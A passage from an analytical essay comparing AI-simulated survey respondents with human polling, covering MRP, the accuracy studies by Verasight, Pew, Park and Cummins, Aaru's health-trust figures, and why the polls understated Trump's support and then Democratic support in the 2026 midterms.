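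Suppose a state has three groups, making up 50%, 30% and 20% of its adults, and the model estimates their support for a policy at 40%, 60% and 70%, respectively. The estimate for the state is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70, or 52%. The survey may have reached only three people in the smallest group, so the model also uses responses from similar people elsewhere. It can produce an estimate this way even for a group in which the survey reached nobody.

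Even the census counts are often partly guesses. Marbach explains that statistical offices withhold detailed local tables for privacy, and that censuses rarely ask about party, one of the best predictors of opinion, so researchers commonly fill in the missing counts with further assumptions. Marbach prefers to report the full range of estimates the published tables allow, which seems more honest, though a range is harder for a newspaper to headline.

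MRP resembles simulation because it attributes opinions to people whom nobody interviewed. Silver Bulletin classes it as a model for that reason, and objects when people who use MRP talk as though they had collected original data in every state or district. But MRP's predictions come from real people's answers to the survey question, so they will change if the public changes its mind and the researcher runs the survey again.

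Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which Morris co-wrote, describes a November 2026 test that kept the second step of the method and replaced the first. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a population table with 21 million cells, which they had matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. Then an OpenAI model, rather than a statistical model fitted to survey answers, supplied each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The forecasts did somewhat worse than polling averages. Little else in the method has to change when the survey answers are removed, which is probably why the two kinds of product are so easy to confuse.

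### How much of a modern poll is modelling

In September 2026, Morris argued in the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers that all polls are now models. The article places polls on a spectrum. At one end, a pollster works to choose and reach a representative sample and hardly adjusts it. At the other, the pollster takes whoever is available and relies on statistics to make the sample resemble the population. Pollsters have moved towards the second end because response rates have dropped. Pew's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and even the most rigorous random surveys now get between 1.6% and 3.4%. Online panels pushed pollsters the same way because, as Swasey notes, a pollster using one has to decide in advance how many people from each demographic group to include.

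Morris estimates that polls today are at least 50% or 60% modelling, but says this is a guess. Better evidence comes from Morris's surveys with Verasight, which asked Americans which party they would support for Congress. The published figures from May to July 2026 put the Democrats ahead by 7.1 points. When Morris tried other defensible assumptions about how many people identify with each party, the lead grew to as much as 9.2 points. Morris now recommends that pollsters publish the results under such alternative assumptions alongside the main result.

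Weighting can also make a poll less accurate. If people with less education rarely answer, and those who do are unusually interested in politics, counting them more heavily gives extra influence to people who don't represent their group. Pew found in 2018 that even the best adjustment procedure removed only about 30% of a sample's original bias.

All this supports the claim that polls contain a great deal of modelling, but one of Morris's examples suggests that they still need people's answers. Before Wisconsin's August primary, one pollster's unweighted interviews were wrong about the gap between the leading candidates by about 24 points. Morris reweighted the same interviews to match the people who usually vote in August primaries, and the error fell to about 10 points. Morris already knew the result, which makes a helpful adjustment easier to find. Still, the improvement came from information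 in the interviews that the pollster had used badly and that weights alone could not have supplied.

Morris does not side with the sellers of simulations either. The article calls a well-conducted poll the only instrument that measures what Americans want from their government.

### Recht on measuring and forecasting

Recht's post of 22 October describes how prediction can gradually take the place of interviews. In a classical technique called survey calibration, the researcher uses interviews to correct a prediction, much as a pollster can correct a poll that mixes real and simulated respondents:

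estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − predicted answer) among the people interviewed

Statisticians sometimes add another model, which predicts who will respond. They call the combination doubly robust, because it works if either model is right. Recht objects that both may be wrong, in which case the combination guarantees nothing.

Recht also observes that someone who really believes the prediction can drop the correction. This fairly describes a silicon sample. But the correction is worth keeping, because it is the only part of the formula that would show if that belief were misplaced.

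In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied a version of this formula to 83 questions from two large American surveys. For estimates of an average, adding predictions from models trained on survey answers improved precision about as much as conducting 7 to 12% more interviews, so a survey of 1,000 people became about as precise as one of 1,100. Predictions from language models helped less. The gain is useful when interviews are expensive, but most of the precision still comes from the interviews.

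In the post of 29 October, Recht says that a measurement must correspond to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a quantity that doesn't exist yet. The count of ballots in an election will be a hard fact, but the percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is much less solid. Someone who only wants to predict the ballots can ignore voters and use what forecasters call fundamentals, such as economic growth, whether the incumbent is running, and the president's approval rating. Recht also mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which language models forecast the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy.

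The fundamentals include approval ratings, which come from polls, so even this forecast depends on somebody having asked people what they think.

Recht's distinction is sound, but it separates purposes better than it separates products. A newspaper can use a human poll as a forecast, and a seller could call a simulation an indirect measurement. Indirect measurement can be legitimate. Astronomers can't weigh a star directly, but they can work out its mass from the motion of a companion star, because a heavier star would have made the companion move differently. This may involve a good deal of modelling, but it is still measurement because the result depends on the star's mass. By the same test, a poll measures opinion if its result would have been different had opinion been different.

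Recht would probably object to the word "opinion" in that question, since a yes or no on a survey doesn't show what it represents. This is a serious problem for all polling, but a human poll at least records what certain people said on certain dates, which is a fact about the public, though a limited one.

### When a small group changes its mind

Suppose a group makes up 5% of adults, and 60% of its members support a policy, about what you would expect from their age, income and politics. Then something happens that matters a great deal to this group and hardly at all to anyone else, and its support falls to 30% within a week.

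A poll of 1,000 people would include about 50 members of the group. The topline would drop by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The group's figure would fall by about 30 points, more than its 14-point margin of error, so a pollster who looked at the subgroup would probably notice.

MRP would register part of the fall. In a simplified version, the estimate for a group is a compromise between the answers its members gave and the prediction from their traits. The answers get a share of

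*n* / (*n* + 25),

where *n* is the number of members interviewed. The 25 follows from assuming that a group's real opinion typically lies about 10 points from the prediction. If the people interviewed are typical of the group and the prediction is still 60%, the estimates are:

| Members interviewed | Share given to their answers | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 29% | 51% |
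| 0 | 0% | 60% |

The last row describes a silicon sample with no fresh information. Both sides of the argument have a point. Moving from 50 interviews to 10 is a matter of degree, and a poll with very few members of a group is already mostly a model of that group. But with no interviews, the estimate can't reflect any change in the group's opinion.

Human polls can miss the shift too. The people who changed their minds may be too angry to talk to a pollster, and a few heavily weighted respondents can skew the result. In one 2016 poll that Scientific American described, one man counted for up to 300 times as much as the respondent with the lowest weight. If he had changed his mind, the poll might have shown the same change among everyone like him.

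A seller would object that commercial simulations do get fresh information, because their models are given current news. This is a good objection when the event is widely reported and its effect is predictable. A model given a report of a factory closing can reasonably estimate that the workers are unhappy. But that estimate is based on how such people tend to react, so it is least reliable when they react unexpectedly.

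The available evidence gives some reason for doubt. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), the older OpenAI model GPT-5.1 reproduced people's opinions before a deliberation, but showed them changing in the wrong direction afterwards. Parikh and colleagues examined answers that researchers had collected from several models almost daily during the 2024 campaign, and found that internet access did not consistently correct the errors. Those models are also old now, and they were giving percentages for the whole electorate rather than answering as individual voters.

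*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested slower changes with six models, some of them more recent. It took survey questions that people in the same country had answered in two different years and asked each model to predict the answers for both. The two predictions tended to be close even when public opinion had changed a lot, as in Bangladesh, where the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. For large shifts of opinion about democracy or social inequality, the models got the direction right only about half the time. The prompts named the year but included no news, so a system given news might do better.

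### Simulations built on recent answers

Weighted and simulated polls are hardest to distinguish when a company gives its model recent answers from real people. Gallup's digital twins start from interviews, and Electric Twin uses its clients' survey data. These systems contain observations of the public, so calling their results made up would be unfair. The distinction depends on which questions those people answered and when.

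In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave language models some of each person's answers to a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's other answers. The models were right 67% of the time on partisan attitudes but only 23% on sovereignty, one of the central issues in Taiwanese politics. A sudden change of opinion about sovereignty would therefore show up in such a system only if it also changed the answers the model was given, and only to the extent that the model could infer the change from them. MRP estimates the opinions of people who did not answer a question from those who did, while a twin estimates a person's opinion on one question from their answers to others, which after a few months are also out of date.

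Other mixtures start from something people said without being asked. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch feed opinions from social media into MRP and correct for the kind of people who post them. Real people held those opinions, and a sudden shift among people who post a lot could appear there before any pollster had written a question about it, though a shift among people who never post would not.

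Simulated polls can also fill gaps in past surveys. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes work by Kim and Lee, who trained language models on surveys repeated over many years, then estimated the answers for years in which nobody had asked the question. The results are plainly predictions, but pollsters cannot go back to a year such as 1993 and conduct the missing interviews.

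## How closely synthetic respondents match real people

Some researchers have put the same survey questions to people and to language models and compared the percentages. Others have tested whether a model can predict how people will react in an experiment. Silicon sampling has mostly done badly in the survey comparisons, but models have predicted the results of experiments surprisingly well, so both sides of the argument can cite good research.

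### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight has published a detailed series of survey comparisons. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes the first, which compared 1,500 real people with their synthetic counterparts. In the results quoted by FlowingData, the toplines for Trump's approval and the congressional vote were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and it reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump.

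The 4-point error came from GPT-4o-mini, a now long-outdated OpenAI model. It is less impressive than it looks because most of the model's errors about individual people cancelled out. Morris and colleagues later reported that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump had synthetic counterparts who approved. Since the topline still overstated disapproval, the model must have made even more mistakes in the other direction.

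By June 2026 Verasight had run three more experiments, and in the last one the researchers tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from Census Bureau data, so each agent had a real person's age, race, income and location. They then used about 15,000 recent Verasight interviews to estimate each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, read each profile and gave the probability that the agent would choose each possible answer to 16 questions. Finally, the researchers weighted the results like an ordinary poll. Some of the errors were:

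| Question | Average error per answer option, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The average difference from the benchmark across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The results for Congress and Trump are good, because a second human poll of 1,000 people might have differed from the benchmark by nearly as much. But on those two questions, a person's party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in the answers. The US operation in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training ended, and party loyalty doesn't indicate whether someone has heard of it.

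Most attempts to reduce the error had little effect. Going from 500 agents to 5,000 cut the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, which is consistent with FiftyPlusOne's argument about sample size. Live news and newer models didn't help in Verasight's tests, and neither did combining several models, which is Electric Twin's main technique. Having the model reason through each agent's background before answering produced the only large improvement, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

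The simulation's best results also depended on human polling. Verasight estimates that 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000. Those interviews supplied the benchmark for Trump's approval, so anyone who paid for them would already have that figure.

Synthetic respondents were less accurate on subjects outside politics. In an earlier test with GPT-5.2, Morris and colleagues simulated 2,000 people on 52 questions, mostly about health care, education, technology and daily life, and found an average error of 14.5 points. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff had invited outside researchers to submit questions, and the 52 questions apparently came from them. That makes the test fairer, since Verasight could not pick questions it expected a model to get wrong.

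Verasight, which sells human surveys, and Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, both stand to gain when simulations fail. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test in which Prolific tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans by giving a model more and more information, up to full interview transcripts. Prolific's researchers concluded that simulation suits exploratory work and should not replace measurement.

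Pew has no such product to protect, but its reputation is built on interviewing people. In Pew's study, published on 30 September 2026, Smith reports that digital twins were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also made some opinions look nearly universal, which is rare in a real survey.

Recht liked the Pew study but asked which of the two samples was right, given that the human one came from an online survey panel. For most opinions nobody can say for certain, but election forecasts can be checked against results. Verasight reported that its synthetic forecasts for 14 Senate races in November 2026 typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. That gap is smaller than the survey comparisons might have suggested.

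### What an interview adds

The most favourable survey evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project whose lead researcher went on to found Simile. The team has since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model.

An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The same people then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, and took part in several experiments. Researchers built simulations of each person from different material, such as a demographic profile, the interview, or the interview together with other survey answers. They withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the material. Two weeks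 later the participants took the survey again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

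The best simulation was about 92% as accurate as the people themselves, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline (59.3% accuracy) and the people's own accuracy (79.5%) each method closes. The interview and survey answers together close about two thirds of it. A demographic profile, the method most people use for silicon sampling, closes about one twentieth.

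A conventional statistical program scored 72.6%, about the same as the best simulation. But it had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The language model did not need those answers, which is an advantage for a company that wants to try a question nobody has asked yet.

In games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, none of the simulations, including those based on interviews, predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. The simulated players behaved too much like the people in economics textbooks, who maximise their earnings.

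Tianyi Peng and colleagues had got much weaker results in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Each of their twins had access to its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the team ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between twin and person was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The newer model probably explains part of the difference from Park's results. Subject matter may explain another part, because a two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions covers many of the topics in a general social survey but provides little information about their views on hiring algorithms.

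### Groups that are too alike and too different

Researchers seem to disagree about how simulation distorts subgroups. Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, but Verasight's strongest simulation made Republicans and Democrats too moderate, pulling each group towards an even split. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the full sample.

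Like the stereotyping that Courtney Kennedy objects to, much of this conflict can come from giving everyone in a group its most likely answer. Compare two pairs of groups:

| | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|
| Groups on opposite sides | 70% and 40% | 100% and 0% |
| Groups on the same side | 70% and 55% | 100% and 100% |

The model turns a 30-point gap into a 100-point gap in the top row and erases a 15-point gap in the bottom row. The same mistake causes both errors, and it also produced the near-universal answers that Pew noticed. Real models are rarely this extreme, but a weaker version of the mistake would have the same effects, so whether a model overstates or understates a gap can depend on the question.

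Simulated answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups. In Park's demographic simulations, the answers were only 70% as spread out as the real ones, but the average correlation between a simulated person's attitudes and ideology was 0.57, against 0.26 among the real participants. Multiplying spread by correlation gives a rough measure of the gap between liberals and conservatives, which was about 1.5 times as large in the simulations as among the real participants. The simulated conservatives resembled each other too much and the liberals too little. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the exaggeration to roughly a quarter.

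The habit shown in the table does not explain why Verasight's simulated partisans were too moderate, because its researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. But they also estimated each agent's party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate statistical models. Such estimates are less consistent with each other than a real person's views, so the simulation may have contained too many Republicans who had voted for Harris. This would make the parties look more moderate without doing the same to racial groups, since each agent's race came from a census record. Morris and colleagues found no such problem among groups such as Black voters, and called the contrast paradoxical.

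*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 3 December 2026) suggests that no simple correction will fix the differences between groups in simulated polls. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics from health to crime. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Giving every group the survey's overall average was more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups. A company that shrank all its simulated differences by a fixed amount would therefore make some of them more accurate and others less.

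The errors were also larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Interviews may help reduce these gaps. In Park's study, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 when the model had interviews and survey answers. It is unclear why Pew's twins did so badly for Black adults when Verasight's agents showed no unusual problem with that group. The teams' different methods or questions could be the reason.

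### Small choices with large effects

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt, which personal details to include, and a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. They seldom have a strong reason to prefer one option to another. Cummins (2025) tested how much these choices matter in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

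Cummins used the answers of 85 real people to two psychological questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve in life and the other about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins then simulated all 85 people with 252 combinations of settings. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link, no link, or a link in the opposite direction. One combination using GPT-3.5 came very close to the real correlation, with 0.24. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5 changed the result to 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.

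The human figure is uncertain too, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins used half of the real participants to predict the other half, the typical error was 0.24, almost the same as the 0.26 for the simulations, which makes the wide range less damning. But the settings that most often beat the human half-sample gave the model little or no information about the people, which defeats the purpose of simulating them.

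In a second test, Cummins used 500 people from a 2016 election survey to repeat part of the GPT-3 research by Lisa Argyle's team that had made silicon sampling popular. The test measured how well a simulation reproduces the relationships among eleven facts and opinions, such as age, church attendance and vote. Argyle's original simulation scored 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations, and the 53 that produced usable results scored from 0.23 to 0.84. So even with a larger sample, some of the variation came from the method.

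One remedy is to choose the settings that best match some real answers, then check them on other real answers. This failed badly in the small study, where the best settings were off by 0.003 for the half of the people used to choose them and by 0.381 for the other half. In the larger study they held up much better, with their score falling from 0.877 to 0.804. A company can therefore tune a simulation, but only with a good number of human answers, and Cummins wonders why a researcher who needs that many would not just collect the human data.

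Cummins measured relationships between answers, so these figures don't measure how much a poll's topline results would change. Human pollsters also make debatable choices, but the teams in Nate Cohn's Florida experiment all worked from the same people's answers, which limited how much their results could differ.

### Why experiments are easier to predict

In July 2026 Nature published the strongest evidence in favour of simulated people, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show one group a message and another group something else or nothing, then compare the answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate people in each group and calculated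 the effects from the simulated answers.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects across a slightly different set of 476. The model's predictions equalled or beat those of human forecasters. The model could not have memorized all the results, because its training data ended before many of the studies came out.

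Eva Vivalt's work of October 2026 extends this to economics. Recht found its forecasts of randomised trials surprisingly accurate, though his post doesn't give a figure. The trials were in the American Economic Association's registry, where researchers record their plans in advance, and the results appeared in 2026. Early drafts of some may have circulated before then, so a recent model could have seen a few of the results, but probably not most of them.

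DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found across 100 projects that people's average forecast was also quite a good guide to the real effect, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters.

These successes are compatible with poor results on opinion polls because an effect is a difference between two groups. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 46% do after reading an argument for it. A simulation gives 55% and 61%. It overstates support by 15 points both times, but it gets the 6-point effect right because the errors cancel out. A poll measures only the level of support, so a simulated poll would be off by the full 15 points.

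A high correlation is also easier to achieve than an accurate estimate. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1. In the five experiments in Park's study, the best simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but typically overstated their size by a factor of 4.9. For simulations from demographic profiles, the factor was 8.2.

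Overestimating an effect matters to anyone who uses a simulation to plan a real experiment, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who believed an effect was 4.9 times its true size would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. In one of the five experiments, the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic simulation produced a statistically significant one.

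So this research gives a campaign a fairly good reason to try a simulation to find out which of ten messages works best, but it gives a newspaper little reason to rely on one when reporting what share of the public trusts nurses.

### Aaru's figures for doctors and nurses

Aaru's figures of 52.6% for trust in physicians and 52.1% for trust in nurses are hard to compare with a human poll without the wording of its question, because small differences in wording matter a great deal. People may think better of their own doctor than of doctors in general, and they may trust a doctor's advice about a sore knee more than advice about maternal mortality.

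The American Medical Association's poll asked about people's own primary care physicians, which is a fairly good match for Axios's wording, "own doctors and nurses". If Aaru asked about that, its figure of 52.6% was probably much too low. But Heartland Forward's sheet mentions only physicians and nurses, not people's own. If Aaru asked about the professions in general, or asked people to pick the sources they trusted most, the figure could be about right.

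Aaru's near-tie, with nurses half a point behind doctors, is a little suspicious. Americans have rated nurses well ahead of doctors for honesty and ethics in Gallup polls for many years. Honesty is not quite the same as trust, but some of that lead would probably show up in a question about trust too.

Aaru's simulation alone is also weak support for the word "majority" in Axios's statement, because its figure for physicians was only 2.6 points above half. If the simulation had an error of 6.6 points, the average in Verasight's best attempt, the real figure could be 46%. With an error of 14.5 points, Verasight's average for its broader set of questions, it could be 38%. Aaru may well do better than Verasight, but it has not published anything that would show this for health questions.

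### Heartland Forward's simulation and its human poll

KAConsulting's July poll for Heartland Forward can also be compared with the March simulation. According to Axios, 77% of the 1,001 registered voters polled said that maternal health in America needs to improve. In the simulation, 88% of simulated respondents called maternal mortality a serious problem.

The difference between the questions makes the gap harder to explain. Someone who thinks too many mothers are dying would presumably also say that maternal health needs to improve, so the July figure should have been at least as high. It was 11 points lower, in a poll with a margin of error of 3 points.

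The July poll suggests a possible reason. After KAConsulting told voters that there are 17.9 deaths per 100,000 births and that most of these are preventable, the share who wanted improvement rose from 77% to 86%, close to the simulated 88%. The share rose most among those who had known least about the subject, including Republican women (21 points) and Trump voters (17 points). Such statistics almost certainly appear many times in a language model's training data. Its simulated respondents may therefore answer like people who have just been told the figures, unless the model is very good at producing answers that don't reflect them.

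This is only a guess. Aaru may have included similar facts in its question, and "serious problem" may be an easy phrase to agree with. The two studies also covered different populations and were four months apart.

The policy questions are even harder to compare. Axios's list of proposals from the July poll includes telehealth for high-risk pregnancies, with 88% support, and broader pregnancy care that covers mental health and chronic disease, with 87%. The descriptions don't mention who would pay. Aaru put support for paid leave from employers at 79%, and both that figure and the one for telehealth could be accurate.

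Axios's account of the July poll includes nothing comparable to the simulated figures on complications in pregnancy or childbirth, which most needed checking. Ratto found that models erase real differences between groups on some questions about access to services and other lived experience, so the higher figure Aaru gave for rural people deserves particular caution. Heartland Forward could have cheaply resolved much of this uncertainty by adding a few of its March questions, word for word, to KAConsulting's interviews with 1,001 voters.

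## Whether AI explains polls that understated Trump's support

AI almost certainly had nothing to do with the polls that understated Donald Trump's support, although conservative articles about the essay mentioned the two together. Two of the three misses happened before ChatGPT existed, and professional reviews of the polls point to other causes.

### The size of the misses

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviews the polls after each presidential election. In its latest review, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, compared polls from the last two weeks of each campaign with the results. The table gives the average error in the gap between the two candidates:

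| Election | National polls | State polls |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.0 points too Republican | 1.9 points too Republican |
| 2016 | 1.0 point too Democratic | 3.3 points too Democratic |
| 2020 | 3.7 points too Democratic | 4.0 points too Democratic |
| 2024 | 2.5 points too Democratic | 2.6 points too Democratic |

Despite the poor reputation of the 2016 polls, AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* explains that national polls did well that year, though polls in the battleground states often missed. In 2024 the state polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944, but they still understated Trump's support. It is rare for polls to understate the same party's support in three presidential elections in a row. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when Trump was not on the ballot, the polls hardly favored either party.

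In 2024, national polls had Kamala Harris 0.2 points too high and Trump 2.3 points too low. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump’s support again* (2024) describes the same pattern in 2020, when the final averages had Joe Biden's share almost exactly right and Trump's about three points too low. Pasek and colleagues think this may mean the samples had too few Republicans rather than too many Democrats. But a poll's percentages have to add up to 100, so the points missing from Trump's share must have gone to undecided voters and minor candidates. The pattern could therefore also come from people who told pollsters they were undecided and then voted for Trump.

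### Why Trump's voters were hard to count

The leading explanation is nonresponse bias, and even a small amount can spoil a poll. Suppose an electorate is split evenly, and 3% of Harris voters answer a pollster's calls but only 2.8% of Trump voters do. The sample will then be 51.7% for Harris and 48.3% for Trump, a false Harris lead of about 3.4 points.

Pasek and colleagues saw something like this in raw data shared by 24 polling firms. Before weighting, the interviews leaned towards the Democrats by an average of 8.6 points. Weighting by traits such as age and education reduced the lean to 5.5 points, and also weighting by 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. The people who answered were therefore more Democratic than others of the same age and education.

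Balancing samples by place of residence didn't solve the problem either. In Republican areas, Republicans were less likely than their Democratic neighbours to end up in a poll, so a pollster could interview the right number of people in a rural county and still get too many Democrats. Polls also overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters and included too few people who had skipped 2020 but voted in 2024, many of whom leaned Republican. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden, which most pollsters did not anticipate.

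Nobody has fully explained why Trump's supporters answer polls less often. Charles Franklin, a pollster who later joined the AAPOR task force, said in Marianas Variety's *Once again, polls underestimated Trump. Experts only have a hunch why* that it was hard to escape the idea of "a challenge in reaching Trump voters". Trump may have contributed to this. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024), AAPOR's review of the 2020 polls noted that he had told supporters the polls were fake, which could have turned answering one into "a political act". This explanation remains a guess, and Courtney Kennedy of Pew said it would be hard to study.

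### Whether those polls used synthetic respondents

No poll in 2016 could have used a language model to stand in for voters, because no model could do it then. GPT-3, which Lisa Argyle's team later used to test the idea, came out in 2020, when national polls had their largest error of Trump's three elections.

Pasek and colleagues sent a questionnaire about 2024 polling to 86 of the most active polling organisations, and 39 completed it. They asked how each firm had collected its answers, with "AI responses" among the options. None said it had used them, although one was not sure.

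That is good evidence but not proof, since more than half of the organisations didn't reply and a firm that invented its respondents might not admit it. But the error was much the same as in earlier years and came with familiar problems of response and turnout, so AI isn't needed to explain it.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls understated support for Democrats instead. Morris (2026) reported ten days after the election that polls of the national House vote had put the Democrats about 9 points ahead, while the party was on course to win by about 14. Across the House vote and the individual races with nearly complete counts, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. The polls understated Democratic senator Jon Ossoff's margin in Georgia by almost 10 points.

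Keeter (2026), reviewing the polls for Pew in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that they got the direction right and generally understated the size of the Democrats' advantage. Early verdicts sounded contradictory, but both were fair. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’* (2026) quoted a Guardian report that praised the polls for foreseeing a Democratic wave. A few hours later, Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quoted an article in The Atlantic about how badly they had undercounted Democrats. Some polling averages did get the direction wrong. RealClearPolling's had the wrong candidate ahead for governor of Texas and for the Senate in South Carolina, as Stevenson noted in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

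The size of the miss varied by pollster. Stevenson (2026) examined six close Senate races for Newsweek in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*. The final polls by The New York Times and Siena were off by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for Emerson's, which covered four of the six races.

Pollsters may have caused part of this error by correcting for the previous one. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, an Axios article by Rothschild (2026), reported that pollsters had weighted nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 by party or past vote. This weighting helps when the same people turn out again, but Pasek and colleagues had warned a year earlier that it can "hard-code past electoral composition into a poll". In October, The Washington Post warned that polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate might understate Democratic support if Trump's voters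 stayed at home.

Many of them did. Trump won in 2024 by about 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5. According to The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted, 97% of Harris's voters chose Democrats for the House and 2% chose Republicans, while 91% of Trump's voters chose Republicans and 7% chose Democrats. A pollster who weighted likely voters to match the 2024 result would have had 3.25 points too few Harris voters and 3.25 points too many Trump voters. Given how each group voted, that error alone would understate the Democrats' lead by almost 6 points.

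Morris blames likely-voter models, the rules pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote, and thinks those that relied most on past voting did worst. In Morris's own polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. They also matched The Voter Poll on how they had voted in 2024 and how many had switched sides. Morris therefore concludes that good pollsters reached the right people but misjudged who would turn out.

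This comparison isn't fully independent. Verasight conducts Morris's polls and, by its own account, was also a primary contributor of data to The Voter Poll, so the two might share an error. Morris also acknowledges that the test can't rule out every kind of nonresponse. But Keeter reports that Democrats were again more willing than Republicans to take surveys. That would make a poll too Democratic, and the polls were too Republican, so pollsters seem to have overcorrected for it.

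The midterms count against the belief that pollsters shade their results to help Democrats. They also show that the misses on Trump were not a fixed bias that a critic could correct for in the next poll.

### Whether simulation would have done better

Simulated Trump voters can't refuse to answer, which in theory gives simulations an advantage over polls, but the company still has to know what the people who refuse polls would have said. Suppose 70% of the voters in a group of rural counties back Trump, but only 64% of those who take polls do. A model that learned about these counties from polls will estimate his support at about 64%. A model that learned from the last election's results would do better, as long as the next election resembles the last one.

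Aaru's 2024 forecast is the best-known attempt. Silver Bulletin reports that on 2 November Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, while Silver Bulletin's own forecast, which relies on human polls, gave her 48.2%. Trump, the favourite in Silver Bulletin's forecast but not in Aaru's, won three days later.

Trump's win is very weak evidence about which method is better. Ignoring the tiny chance that somebody else would win, Aaru had given Trump a 49.5% chance and Silver Bulletin had given him 51.8%. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should now favour Silver Bulletin's by about 51 to 49. If the two kept disagreeing by the same amount and Silver Bulletin's odds were exactly right every time, it would take about 2,800 presidential elections, or more than 11,000 years, for the results to favour it by 20 to 1. A Harris win would likewise have been weak evidence for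 Aaru's method.

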